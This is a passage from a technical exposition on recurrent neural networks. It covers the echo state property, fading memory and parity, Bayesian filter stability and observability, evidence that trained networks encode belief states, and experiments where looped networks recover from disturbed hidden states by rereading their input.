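A claim that a network has the echo state property is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the inputs. *Echo State Property Linked to an Input* (Manjunath and Jaeger, 2013) defines the property for a single input sequence that extends infinitely into the past and the future. The network has the property for that input if exactly one sequence of hidden states is consistent with it. A single pulse is not enough to give the cell with $w = 2$ this property, because the cell could have been on either side before the pulse. If pulses of 3 recur throughout the past, only one sequence of hidden states is possible, however long the gaps between pulses.

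Zero input is the worst case for tanh networks because the slope of tanh is steepest at zero. Strong inputs push the units toward the flat ends of tanh, where differences shrink. In a 2001 report, Jaeger already described the cell with $w = 2$ and noted that the property returns if all inputs lie between 3 and 4. The argument of tanh is then at least $3 - 2 = 1$, where the slope is at most 0.42, so each update multiplies differences by at most $2 \times 0.42 = 0.84$.

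Manjunath and Jaeger also prove a zero–one law for inputs from a stationary ergodic source, roughly a random source whose statistics stay constant over time and show up in full in any single long run. For such a source, a given network has the property with probability 0 or 1. If the cell receives a pulse of 3 with probability 1 in 1,000 at each step and a zero otherwise, it has the property with probability 1, because almost every history contains infinitely many pulses. An engineer can thus expect one typical long recording to be representative of the rest.

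Their more practical result is a sufficient condition on the average strength of the inputs, but as printed it can hold even when the inputs don't fix the hidden state. For the single cell, the average of $|x| - 1.69$, with steps where $|x| < 2$ counted as zero, must exceed half the natural logarithm of $w$. With $w = 10$ and a constant input of 3, the average is 1.31 and half the logarithm is 1.15, so the condition holds. Yet the cell can rest near $+1$ or near $-1$, since $\tanh(-10 + 3)$ is almost exactly $-1$. The proof assumes that the recurrent term $wh$ stays between −1 and 1, but here it can reach 10.

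The error does not affect the broader point that inputs can produce convergence where the weights alone do not. In *Chasing the Echo State Property*, Gallicchio (2018) examined input-driven networks on two benchmark datasets and concluded that the property holds much more widely than the usual conditions on the weights suggest.

### Forgetting the starting state and forgetting old inputs

The two-copy test compares different starting states under the same inputs. Another question is whether inputs from long ago still influence the hidden state. Boyd and Chua (1985) studied this in *Fading Memory and the Problem of Approximating Nonlinear Operators with Volterra Series* for any device that turns an input stream into outputs. A device has fading memory if two input histories that are close in the recent past lead to nearly the same output now, even if they are far apart in the remote past.

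The formal definition of fading memory compares two input histories by multiplying their difference $k$ steps ago by a weight that falls to zero as $k$ grows. For every history and every tolerance $\varepsilon$, there must be a $\delta$ such that if another history's weighted differences from it are all below $\delta$, the present outputs differ by less than $\varepsilon$. Boyd and Chua's example of a device without fading memory is a peak detector, which outputs the largest input it has received. A single spike can determine its output for years if no larger input arrives.

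A contracting network has fading memory. Inputs more than $k$ steps old affect the current state only through the hidden state $k$ steps ago, so replacing all of them changes the current state by at most $c^k D$. For the cell with $w = 0.5$, whose states lie between −1 and 1, this bound is less than 0.001 at $k = 11$.

Researchers long used these notions interchangeably. Ortega and Rossmannek (2025), in *Echoes of the Past*, put them into a common language and worked out which implies which. They distinguish two kinds of forgetting:

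- **State forgetting:** any two hidden states converge when the network receives the same inputs from then on.
- **Input forgetting:** the same holds for any two hidden states that some infinite history could have produced. Such states represent two different pasts, so the comparison is really between two input histories that agree only on the recent inputs.

State forgetting implies input forgetting, because input forgetting covers only some of the states. The reverse can fail, as it does for a counter that stays at 0 if it is at 0 and otherwise goes up by one at each step. A counter at any positive value must have started finitely many steps ago, so 0 is the only value with an infinite past. Input forgetting therefore holds trivially, although counters started at 0 and 1 keep moving further apart. The difference matters because a fault can put a network into a state that no input history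 would have produced, and only state forgetting guarantees recovery from such a state.

The counter needs unlimited range. If the hidden states and inputs stay within closed, bounded ranges and the update is continuous, Ortega and Rossmannek's results imply that the echo state property guarantees fading memory and both kinds of forgetting. The forgetting then also has a common rate, meaning that for any desired distance, there is a number of steps after which every pair of copies is within that distance under every input sequence. Conversely, input forgetting at a common rate implies the echo state property.

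The rate must be the same for all input sequences. One of the supposedly equivalent definitions in Jaeger's original report allowed it to depend on the sequence. Tobias Strauss pointed out the mistake, and Jaeger's report was corrected in 2010.

An example by Ortega and Rossmannek shows what can happen when states do not converge at a common rate. The hidden state is a number between 0 and 1, with 0 and 1 treated as the same point, so the states form a circle. The update ignores the input and squares the number. Every state converges to the point where 0 and 1 meet, so the network forgets its starting state. But a current value of 0.5 could have come from about 0.71, which could have come from about 0.84, and every other value can also be traced back forever. Every state is therefore consistent with the infinite input history, and the echo state property fails. The time to converge has no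 upper limit. A copy of the network that starts at 0.999 needs 10 steps to fall below 0.4, and one that starts at 0.999999 needs 20.

In practice, a network starts at a definite time from a more or less arbitrary state. Ortega and Rossmannek explain that state forgetting then ensures its hidden state is close to the one the infinite history would have produced, after a waiting period. Running a few copies from random starting states can give some evidence of this and a typical waiting time, but it may miss a rare starting state that takes far longer.

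### Parity

A running parity bit records whether the number of ones received so far is odd or even:

$$p_t = p_{t-1} \oplus x_t = p_0 \oplus x_1 \oplus \dots \oplus x_t.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means addition in which $1 + 1 = 0$. Anyone who knows the starting bit and all the inputs can compute the current bit exactly, so in that sense the input history fixes it. Unlike the truck's destination bit, this bit responds to new inputs throughout.

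Parity still has the echo state property for no input sequence. An input of 0 leaves the bits of two copies unchanged, and an input of 1 flips both. Copies that start with different bits therefore disagree forever, and no input can do what the pulse does. Even an infinite input history is consistent with two opposite sequences of bits. As with the service robot's position estimate, the inputs determine only changes in the bit, not its value.

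Parity also lacks fading memory. Changing the input just before the last million flips the parity but leaves those million inputs the same. If the inputs are independent fair coin flips, a guess based on any recent window that leaves out earlier inputs is right exactly half the time.

A contracting network therefore cannot track parity indefinitely. Suppose two input sequences differ only in their first item. Their parities differ at every later step, but the network's hidden states converge. If $c = 0.9$, the states start at most 2 apart, and the readout needs them at least 0.01 apart to distinguish odd from even, the network must fail on one of the two sequences within 51 further steps. It could still pass every test on sequences of 20 items.

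Two theorems extend this beyond parity. Boyd and Chua prove that a polynomial in a fixed number of recent inputs can approximate any discrete-time device with fading memory, to any accuracy and for all time, as long as the inputs are bounded. *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines* (Hammer and Tiño, 2003) proves that definite memory machines, which respond only to a fixed number of the latest inputs, can approximate any contracting recurrent network arbitrarily well on sequences of any length. Small initial weights make a network contracting, so training starts with a bias toward short memory.

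Giving up contraction does not by itself solve parity. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) considers layers with an affine recurrence whose factors are never negative, as in Mamba-2. When such a layer receives an endless row of ones, each entry of its hidden state decays to a constant, stays where it is or grows to the limit of the number format. The correct parity keeps alternating, so at some point the readout must be wrong. A factor that can turn negative removes this obstacle:

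$$h_t = (1 - 2x_t)\,h_{t-1}, \qquad h_0 = 1.$$

The layer multiplies $h$ by $-1$ when the input is 1 and by $1$ when the input is 0. Both factors have absolute value 1, so the layer never shrinks an error in $h$.

### What convergence costs

The conflict between remembering and recovering also arises in tasks other than parity. Suppose two copies of a network receive different inputs at one step and the same inputs afterwards. If the network remembers the difference, the copies' hidden states stay different. A fault that creates the same difference between their hidden states at that step will last exactly as long, because the update depends on the current state and not on how it arose. An error in anything the network remembers without help from later inputs can therefore persist too.

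In a contracting network, the constant $c$ limits how long both the effect of an input and an error in the estimated state can last. If $c = 0.5$, both fall below 1 per cent of their initial size within seven steps. To retain 1 per cent of an input's effect after 1,000 steps, a network needs $c$ of at least 0.9954, and some errors may then also take 1,000 steps to fade to 1 per cent. *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models* (Singh and Raman, 2025) describes the memory horizon as growing like $1/(1-c)$, which gives 2 steps for $c = 0.5$ and about 217 for $c = 0.9954$.

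A network's memory is limited even when its state converges slowly. The usual measure is memory capacity, which is calculated by reconstructing each past input from the current hidden state with linear regression and adding up the fractions of variance explained. Jaeger showed that the total cannot exceed the number of units when the inputs are independent. A network of 100 units could therefore reproduce at most 100 past inputs perfectly, or 200 with half the variance explained for each. *Memory and forecasting capacities of nonlinear recurrent networks* (Gonon, Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2020) extends the bound to inputs that are correlated over time. The bound applies only to what a linear readout can recover.

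Losing the echo state property can also be useful. The cell with $w = 2$ has two stable responses to the same inputs, so it can store one bit for as long as its inputs stay weak. *The echo index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues, 2020) shows that networks can compute reliably without the property.

*The Cost of Long Memory* (2026) derives limits on the memory of contracting networks and identifies two situations that those limits do not cover. First, the input stream itself may have a long memory. If the temperature in the truck changes slowly, a network with a short memory can use the latest readings to estimate roughly what the temperature was an hour ago. Second, a network may contract for some inputs and not for others, as Mamba can with its input-dependent decay factor.

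The second possibility suits the truck's destination bit. A network could use a factor of 1 when it receives a thermometer reading and a factor of 0 when it receives a new destination. Over a long series of journeys, it would have the echo state property, because each departure erases the effect of everything before it. No fixed-length window of inputs would always be enough to determine the bit, because a journey can take any number of steps. A fault that flips the bit during a journey would still leave it wrong until the next departure.

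## When evidence washes out a wrong belief

A flipped destination bit lasts until the truck's next departure because no input in between bears on it. Suppose instead that a roadside beacon sent the truck a report of its destination every minute, and that one report in five was wrong. It would take a run of reports to establish the destination, so the truck should store a probability, which each report raises or lowers. Bayesian filtering is the theory of how to update such probabilities. Its version of the two-copy test is to give two observers different starting beliefs, show both the same evidence and see whether they come to agree.

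### The Bayesian filter

The standard setting is a hidden Markov model. The world is in one of $S$ states and moves from state $s'$ to state $s$ with probability $P(s \mid s')$, regardless of what happened earlier. In state $s$, the sensor produces measurement $x$ with probability $O(x \mid s)$. An observer sees the measurements but never the state.

The observer's belief state $\pi_t$ is a list of $S$ probabilities, one for each state the world might be in. Each step updates it in two stages:

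$$\bar\pi_t(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s \mid s')\,\pi_{t-1}(s'), \qquad \pi_t(s) = \frac{O(x_t \mid s)\,\bar\pi_t(s)}{\sum_{z} O(x_t \mid z)\,\bar\pi_t(z)}.$$

The first formula predicts the world's new state. The second is Bayes' rule, which multiplies each state's probability by how likely the new measurement is in that state and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. For linear systems with Gaussian noise, these two steps give the Kalman filter.

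The new belief depends only on the old belief and the new measurement, so the filter has the form of a recurrent network whose hidden state is $\pi_t$. A network could in principle run this filter exactly, and no other summary of the past measurements would then improve its predictions or decisions about the world.

The filter needs a starting belief, which may be wrong. A filter is stable if two observers who use the same model and see the same measurements come to agree, whatever beliefs they start from. But Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, so no measurement can raise a probability of exactly zero. If the state never changes, an observer who has ruled out the true state will never come back to it. The theorems therefore require that the wrong starting belief not rule out anything the right one allows. With finitely many states, starting with equal probabilities meets this condition.

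### Two observers and a fixed bit

Suppose the hidden state is a single bit that is always 1. One observer starts with a probability of 0.1 that the bit is 1, and the other starts with 0.9. Both receive the same reports, each of which is independently correct 80 per cent of the time.

The arithmetic is easiest with odds, the probability of 1 divided by the probability of 0. The observers start at odds of 1/9 and 9. A report of 1 multiplies both odds by $0.8/0.2 = 4$, and a report of 0 divides them by 4. Ten reports, eight of them right, multiply the odds by $4^{8-2} = 4096$. The table shows one such run, in which the third and eighth reports are wrong.

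| Reports received | Latest report | Started at 0.1 | Started at 0.9 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.800 |
| 2 | right | 0.640 | 0.993 | 0.353 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.308 | 0.973 | 0.665 |
| 5 | right | 0.877 | 0.998 | 0.122 |
| 7 | right | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.009 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.966 | 1.000 | 0.034 |
| 10 | right | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.002 |

On average, eight of the ten reports are right. In 88 per cent of runs at least seven are right, which raises the doubtful observer's probability for the true state to 0.966 or higher. In about 3 per cent of runs five or fewer are right, and the doubtful observer is no better off than at the start. The gap between the observers can also widen along the way, as it does after both wrong reports, so they tend to move towards agreement over many steps, but not with every measurement.

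If the reports are instead right only half the time, each one multiplies the odds by $0.5/0.5 = 1$. The observers stay at 0.1 and 0.9 forever, although they receive as many reports as before and both apply Bayes' rule correctly.

### When the filter forgets

A theorem about observability generalizes this contrast. In the linear case, observability required different starting states to produce different measurements. When measurements are random, the definition compares their probability distributions instead. *Observability and Nonlinear Filtering* (van Handel, 2007) calls a hidden Markov model observable if different starting distributions over states always give different probability distributions over measurement sequences. The theorem is that in an observable model, the influence of the filter's starting belief vanishes over time, as long as the world's state stays within a closed and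 bounded range.

The proof first uses a result by Blackwell and Dubins that holds for almost any random sequence. If two observers agree on which events are possible, their forecasts of future measurements converge as they see more of the sequence. The proof then uses observability, which means that only one distribution over states fits a given forecast of all future measurements. Observers whose forecasts agree must therefore agree about the state. With the useless reports, both observers expect a fair coin from the beginning, so their forecasts agree even if their beliefs about the bit differ.

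The bounded range matters. In *Uniform Observability of Hidden Markov Models and Filter Stability for Unstable Signals*, van Handel (2009) gives a counterexample in which the state grows exponentially from an unknown starting value $s_0 \geq 1$, and a noisy sensor measures its reciprocal:

$$s_t = s_0 e^{\lambda t}, \qquad \text{signal} = 1/s_t.$$

Different starting values give different laws, so the model is observable. But the signal fades so quickly that an endless recording contains only as much information as one measurement of $1/s_0$ with noise variance $2\lambda$. For $\lambda = 1$ that variance is 2, while $1/s_0$ lies between 0 and 1. The observers' starting beliefs permanently influence their conclusions. To exclude such cases, van Handel requires uniform observability, under which nearly equal laws can come only from nearly equal starting distributions. In linear models with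 Gaussian noise, uniform observability is the same as ordinary observability.

Observability is sufficient for a stable filter but not necessary, because random changes in the hidden state can also bring the observers' beliefs together. If the hidden bit flips with probability 0.1 at each step and the reports are again useless, every prediction step moves both beliefs toward one half and shrinks the gap between them by 20%. After ten steps the observers are at about 0.46 and 0.54, so they nearly agree, but only because both are almost completely uncertain about the bit.

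Detectability covers both routes to agreement. As in the linear case, it requires that any difference the measurements cannot reveal die away by itself. If two starting distributions lead to the same probabilities for the measurements, the world's dynamics must bring the two distributions together. For worlds with finitely many states and a sensor that adds white noise, van Handel proves that the filter is stable if and only if the model is detectable. One can check this condition for a given model with linear algebra.

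The theorem fails without sensor noise. For example, a world could have four places, numbered 0 to 3, on a ring. At each step it stays where it is or moves one place forward, with equal probability, and a perfect sensor reports whether the current place is even or odd. After many steps the world is equally likely to be anywhere, whatever its starting place, so the model is detectable. Yet the filter is not stable. Every move changes the sensor's reading, so an observer can count the moves exactly. The count gives the current place if the observer knows the starting place, but the readings cannot distinguish a start at 0 from a start at 2. Two observers who disagree about which it was will always disagree about the current place.

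If the sensor gives a wrong reading one time in a hundred, the observers gradually lose count and their beliefs converge. The worse sensor thus makes the filter stable, but it also loses knowledge. With the perfect sensor, an observer who knew the starting place could have followed the world indefinitely.

Filter stability can therefore come from mixing in the world or from informative measurements. *Discrete Time Nonlinear Filters with Informative Observations Are Stable* (van Handel, 2008) shows that if a measurement is an invertible function of the state plus noise, then under mild conditions on the function and the noise, the filter is stable for every world, including one that never mixes. Informative measurements are the useful cause for a network that has to track a latent variable, because mixing by itself removes old errors but leaves only an estimate of the world's average behaviour.

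This theorem does not bound how quickly the observers come to agree, and agreement can be slow. Suppose the hidden quantity is a constant number, each measurement adds noise of variance 1, and two observers start with Gaussian beliefs of variance 1 centred on 0 and 10. After $n$ measurements the centres are $10/(n+1)$ apart, so it takes 9 measurements to reduce the gap to 1 and 99 to reduce it to 0.1. Each halving of the gap takes more measurements than the last, whereas it would take a fixed number if the observers forgot their starting beliefs exponentially.

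### How much history is enough

A bound on the speed requires a number for how informative the measurements are. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2007) introduced one in *The Value of Observation for Monitoring Dynamic Systems*. For a belief $\pi$, let $O\pi$ be the distribution of the next measurement that it predicts. The value of observation is the largest $\gamma$ such that, for every pair of beliefs $\pi$ and $\rho$,

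$$\lVert O\pi - O\rho \rVert_1 \;\ge\; \gamma\, \lVert \pi - \rho \rVert_1.$$

The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of probabilities. A model that satisfies the inequality with a positive $\gamma$ is called $\gamma$-observable. If $\gamma = 1$, every measurement reveals the state. If $\gamma = 0$, some pair of different beliefs predicts exactly the same next measurement. A sensor that gives the true state with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ and a random state otherwise has $\gamma = 1 - \varepsilon$. The reports that are right 80 per cent of the time have $\gamma = 0.6$, because they are equivalent to a true report 60 per cent of the time and a coin flip otherwise. The useless reports have $\gamma = 0$.

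To see how $\gamma$ forces beliefs together, measure disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(\pi \Vert \rho)$, which is zero when two beliefs are equal and grows as $\rho$ gives less probability to what $\pi$ considers likely. If $\pi$ is the correct belief, then on average over the next measurement

$$\mathbb{E}\, D(\pi' \Vert \rho') = D(\pi \Vert \rho) - D(O\pi \Vert O\rho),$$

where $\pi'$ and $\rho'$ are the beliefs after Bayes' rule. One measurement reduces the disagreement about the state by exactly as much as the observers disagreed about the measurement. If 0.9 is the correct belief in the two-observer example, the disagreement starts at 1.758. The observers give the next report a probability of 0.74 and 0.26 of being 1, a disagreement of 0.502, so on average 1.256 is left after the first report. The prediction step in between cannot increase the divergence. A positive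 $\gamma$ guarantees that observers who disagree about the state also disagree about the next measurement, and hence that the average falls at every step until they agree.

Even-Dar and colleagues used this argument for an observer whose model of the world is slightly wrong. Such an observer adds a new error at every step. The average divergence $Z_t$ from the correct belief then satisfies

$$Z_{t+1} \le Z_t + \varepsilon - \alpha Z_t^2,$$

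where $\varepsilon$ combines the errors of the model and $\alpha$ is proportional to $\gamma^2$. The bound stops growing where the correction balances the new error, at $Z = \sqrt{\varepsilon/\alpha}$. Without informative measurements, $\alpha$ would be zero and the bound would grow without limit, like the variance of an unmeasured quantity under random disturbances.

The result requires changing the filter so that the observer mixes a small amount of the uniform distribution into the belief at every step. Otherwise a wrong model could push the probability of the true state so close to zero that the mistake might become practically irreversible. The mixing is itself an error, which $\varepsilon$ includes.

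In this analysis old errors shrink only at a polynomial rate. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) improved this to an exponential rate in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a hidden Markov model in which an agent's actions influence the next state. They compare the correct belief with that of an observer who discards everything before the last $t$ steps and starts from equal probabilities. On average the two differ by at most roughly $(1-\gamma^4)^t S$. To bring the difference below $\delta$, a window of about

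$$\frac{\log (S/\delta)}{\gamma^{4}}$$

steps is enough, up to constant and slowly growing factors. A related argument gives a bound that grows only like $1/\gamma^2$ but with the square of the logarithm. Halving $\gamma$ therefore lengthens the sufficient window by a factor of sixteen under one bound and of four under the other. Greater precision is cheap, because the window grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$.

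This lets an agent act almost optimally while remembering only a short window of recent measurements and actions. Golowich and colleagues turn the result into a planning algorithm that avoids the exponential running time of earlier general methods. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022), by the same three researchers, extends it to agents that must also learn the model.

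### Why one step is stricter than many

The inequality must hold for each individual measurement, whereas van Handel's observability concerns the whole sequence. For example, suppose someone picks one of three coins, which land heads with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and tosses it repeatedly. One observer is sure it is the fair coin, and another is sure it is one of the two biased coins and considers them equally likely. Both expect heads on the next toss with probability 0.5, so $\gamma = 0$. But the first observer gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.25, while the second gives $(0.04 + 0.64)/2 = 0.34$, and a long run of tosses identifies the coin.

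One-step observability fails in the example, which has three states but only two possible measurements. Golowich and colleagues point out that it can never hold when there are fewer possible measurements than states. It also fails for the moving object from the linear case, where only position is measured, because one reading contains no information about speed.

Evidence may also arrive late. If the southern depot were much warmer than the northern one, the thermometer would reveal the truck's destination on arrival. The complete recordings for the two destinations would differ, but no window of readings from the middle of the journey would show where the truck was going. An agent in that position must remember the destination until the evidence arrives.

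A wrong belief can persist even when every pair of states produces clearly different measurements. The three coins meet this weaker condition too, but different mixtures of their states can produce the same distribution of measurements. Golowich and colleagues prove that planning under the weaker condition remains exponentially hard in the worst case, given a standard assumption in complexity theory.

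### Do trained networks hold beliefs?

These theorems concern an ideal filter, and a trained network need not be one. Training rewards good predictions or actions, so a network that reaches the best possible performance must act as if it had the relevant beliefs. In experiments on recurrent networks trained across many related tasks, *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) found their behaviour virtually indistinguishable from that of Bayes-optimal agents, though behaviour alone doesn't show what the hidden state contains.

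In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained five kinds of recurrent network by reinforcement learning to estimate the future reward of each action from the history of observations and actions. The networks never received the belief state, which the researchers computed separately by Bayes' rule or an approximation. At intervals during training, the researchers estimated the mutual information between the belief state and the hidden state, which measures, in bits, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

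In one of their environments, a T-shaped maze, the first observation indicates whether the treasure lies up or down after the crossroads, and the agent must remember this while it walks along a corridor of 50 or 100 places. In a harder version, 30 per cent of moves go in a random direction. In the other environment, a hiker must reach the top of a mountain using only noisy readings of the altitude. A variant also hides which way the hiker faces at the start.

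In each environment, both the mutual information and the reward rose during training. The table gives the correlation between them.

| Environment | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, 50 places | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Maze, 100 places | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Maze, 50 places, random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain, unknown direction | 0.60 | 0.62 |

In the 50-place maze, the belief contains at most 6.67 bits, because under the best policy the agent is equally likely to be in any of 102 situations. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the full reward.

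The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither depends on the other. The total in bits can also mislead. The 102 situations are 51 positions in each of two versions of the maze. A hidden state that perfectly encoded the position but held no information about the treasure's location would score 5.67 bits, above the 5-bit threshold, and the agent would still have to guess at the crossroads. The comparison between kinds of network is more convincing, because those that learned the task poorly, such as the LSTM in the maze, also had clearly less information about the belief.

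The input gives the treasure's location only once, like the truck's destination, and the network must remember it. Only the mountain requires a network to combine a continuing stream of noisy evidence, as the Bayesian filter does. The information also rose during training when the agent acted partly or entirely at random, so it was not confined to situations the trained agent would reach. It was lower the more random the actions were.

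Two studies from 2025 support the same conclusion with different methods. *Echo of Bayes* trained recurrent networks in two environments whose true state was known to the researchers but hidden from the agent. The beliefs it reconstructed from the networks' hidden states closely matched the correct ones. *Linear Recurrent Networks Approximate Optimal Filtering in Hidden Markov Models* used sequences from hidden Markov models, for which the best possible predictions can be calculated. Purely linear recurrent networks with a softmax readout, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities, came close to those predictions. The trained networks also contained a low-dimensional representation of the state probabilities, although they had never been given those probabilities.

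### Linear memory and logarithms

It is surprising that a linear recurrence can do this, because Bayes' rule multiplies and divides. Logarithms explain it. Let $\ell_t$ be the logarithm of an observer's odds in the fixed-bit example. Then

$$\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + \begin{cases} +\ln 4 & \text{if the report is 1},\\ -\ln 4 & \text{if the report is 0},\end{cases}$$

which is a linear recurrence, and the readout converts $\ell_t$ back into a probability. In *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) construct a linear filter of this kind that is exact whenever the world's transitions are deterministic. If a state has several possible successors, the prediction step adds probabilities, and logarithms don't turn sums into anything linear. For transitions that are almost deterministic, they construct a second linear filter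 that identifies the state with vanishing error.

In the two-copy test, the two observers' log-odds start $\ln 81 \approx 4.4$ apart and stay that far apart, because every report changes both by the same amount. A network that stores these log-odds lacks the echo state property. Its outputs still converge, because both log-odds grow so large that a difference of 4.4 hardly affects the probabilities. Judging whether evidence has washed out an error therefore requires comparing the readout's outputs for the two hidden states as well as the states themselves.

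A larger error can still last a long time. After 1,000 reports, $\ell_t$ is typically around 832. If a fault reverses the sign of $\ell_t$, the network needs about another 1,000 reports to get back to even odds. A decay factor shortens the recovery. If the network multiplies $\ell_{t-1}$ by 0.99 before adding the new report, $\ell_t$ settles at around 83, which still amounts to certainty, and the network returns to even odds about 69 reports after a reversal. Forgetting was harmful for the truck's destination, which arrived only once, but it does almost no harm here because the evidence keeps coming. The belief also recovers quickly if the bit can really change. With a flip probability of 0.01 per step, the prediction step keeps the belief between 0.01 and 0.99, and four right reports in a row raise it from 0.01 to 0.77.

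### Does the recurrence have to be learned?

A comparison from October 2026 casts doubt on whether finding the belief in a trained network's hidden state shows that training taught the recurrence to filter. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) froze the recurrent weights at their random initial values, trained only the rest of the agent, and compared the results with identical agents whose recurrence was learned. They did this for two architectures, the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the linear recurrent unit (LRU). The LRU's recurrence is linear, with decay factors below 1.

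The first task was to recall a single bit after a long series of zeros. The learned LRU succeeded in every test at delays up to 512 steps, the frozen LRU up to 256, and both GRUs up to 128. The other tasks came from three collections: 18 small control and memory problems, seven robot-control settings that hide either positions or velocities, and four games played from images.

| Tasks | Learned LRU | Frozen LRU | Frozen GRU relative to learned GRU |
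|---|---|---|---|
| 18 control and memory problems | 0.458 | 0.464 | 89% |
| Seven robot-control settings | 831.9 | 791.8 | 92% |
| Four games from images | 0.624 | 0.694 | 95% |

The numbers for the LRU are average final rewards, on a different scale in each collection. Freezing the recurrence reduced the performance of the LRU by at most 5 per cent and that of the GRU by between 5 and 11 per cent.

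Short windows offer an explanation. If the last few dozen measurements are enough to compute a nearly correct belief, a trained readout can compute it from any recurrence that retains those measurements in recoverable form. A random recurrence with fading memory retains recent inputs in this way. A powerful decoder that reconstructs beliefs from a hidden state may therefore be doing the filtering itself on stored inputs, so its success doesn't establish that the recurrence computes beliefs. Lambrechts and colleagues observed that mutual information rises during training, which indicates that learning adds something, but not how much of the Bayesian updating the recurrence itself performs.

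Wang and colleagues' frozen agents were still partly trained, because a small trained layer, which they call a mixer, followed each frozen unit and influenced what the next unit received. When they froze the mixers too, the LRU's average reward on the 18 problems fell from 0.464 to 0.392 and the GRU's from 0.386 to 0.341. They also cite earlier work in which agents with frozen networks failed at tasks that required counting, for which a window of recent inputs would not be enough.

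### Observable but absent from the hidden state

Training limits what a network can track, in addition to the limits set by the world and the sensors. A latent variable may affect every input and still be missing from the hidden state because nothing in training rewarded the network for keeping it.

Suppose the network receives reports about two independent bits, each report correct 80 per cent of the time, but has to answer questions only about the first bit. A network that stores the log-odds of both bits gives the same answers and earns the same reward as one that stores only the log-odds of the first. An ideal observer could determine either bit from the reports. Which of the two networks emerges depends on the initial weights, the size of the hidden state and the details of training.

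Lambrechts and colleagues tested this by adding variables to the maze and mountain tasks that did not affect the reward. Each variable changed by a random step of variance 1 at every time step, and the agent observed it with noise of variance 1. An ideal filter could track such a variable indefinitely with a typical error of about 0.79. During training, the hidden state's information about the relevant variables rose, while its information about the irrelevant ones fell. In the maze, both trends continued long after the agent had found the best policy.

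The information about irrelevant variables fell but did not disappear. With four of them in the maze, the hidden state still contained more information about them than about the relevant variables, because four random walks contain far more information to begin with. Some of it is probably there only because even random weights mix every input reading into the hidden state. A frozen recurrence would retain irrelevant readings as long as relevant ones, except for what the trained layers around it filter out.

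A network that has learned to discard the readings of a variable will not correct its estimate of that variable, however informative the readings are, just as the linear observer's gain never corrected its speed estimate. An engineer who later wants the estimate will find little of it in the hidden state beyond traces of recent inputs. Changing the training objective can prevent this. Lambrechts and colleagues propose adding a term that rewards mutual information between the hidden state and the belief. This requires access to the correct belief, or samples from it, during training, and someone must decide in advance which variables the network should keep.

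## Recovery by rereading the input: experiments on disturbed hidden states

Continuing evidence can correct a wrong belief, and a network can get such evidence by rereading the same input. A looped network with input re-injection rereads its input on every pass. If its hidden state is damaged midway, the original problem is still available, so the network may be able to solve it again. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) ran the clearest test of this idea in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, using small networks that solve mazes and compute prefix sums.

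### Mazes with damaged features

Each network has a first layer that turns the problem $x$ into a grid of features, a block of four convolutional layers that updates the features again and again, and a readout that turns them into a solution. The features $\phi$ are the hidden state. In the basic design, the block receives only the features from the previous pass. In the design with "recall", which is Bansal and colleagues' word for input re-injection, it also receives the problem:

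$$\phi_k = r(\phi_{k-1}) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \phi_k = r([\phi_{k-1}, x]).$$

The maze networks were trained on 9×9 mazes with at most 30 passes. Some were also trained with a "progressive loss", which runs the network for a random number of passes, then trains it to reach the solution starting from the resulting state.

Bansal and colleagues then gave the networks 13×13 mazes and disturbed the features in one of three ways. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 after the first pass, replaced all features with zeros, or swapped in the features the network had produced after 50 passes on a different maze. The table gives the best accuracy on the original maze and, in brackets, the average number of passes to a solution.

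| Network | Undisturbed | Noise | Zeros | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recall | 87% (27.7) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No recall, progressive loss | 95% (16.9) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recall | 100% (23.5) | 100% (35.7) | 96% (35.0) | 97% (33.9) |
| Recall, progressive loss | 100% (22.1) | 100% (25.1) | 100% (22.5) | 100% (28.8) |

The swap came after 50 passes, so the counts for it must start from that point. The paper gives two different times for the zeros, the first pass in the appendix and the fiftieth in the main text.

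Without recall, the network was bound to fail after zeroing, because the hidden state is then the same for every maze and so is the network's answer. After the swap, such a network holds a finished solution to the wrong maze and cannot detect the mismatch. The noise result is more informative, because noise need not erase all information about the maze. But a maze seems to count as solved only if every pixel is right, so a network that scored 0 per cent could still have produced some nearly correct paths.

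Progressive loss cut the number of extra passes the recall network needed after the noise from about 12 with ordinary training to 3. With progressive loss, the network also did almost as well starting from a blank state as from the usual one. In networks without recall, progressive loss raised the undisturbed accuracy but did not help recovery. Those networks cannot reread the input, so training cannot teach them to use it to repair a disturbed state.

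The prefix-sum task is a form of the running parity problem, since each output bit is the parity of all input bits up to that position. A network that reads the bits one at a time can never correct a flipped parity. The networks with recall receive the whole string on every pass, and they recovered from both noise and zeros, although Bansal and colleagues report these results only as curves. The researchers also flipped single input bits after 50 passes, when the network had already solved a 48-bit problem. The network revised its answer, and did so faster for bits near the end of the string, which affect fewer of the sums.

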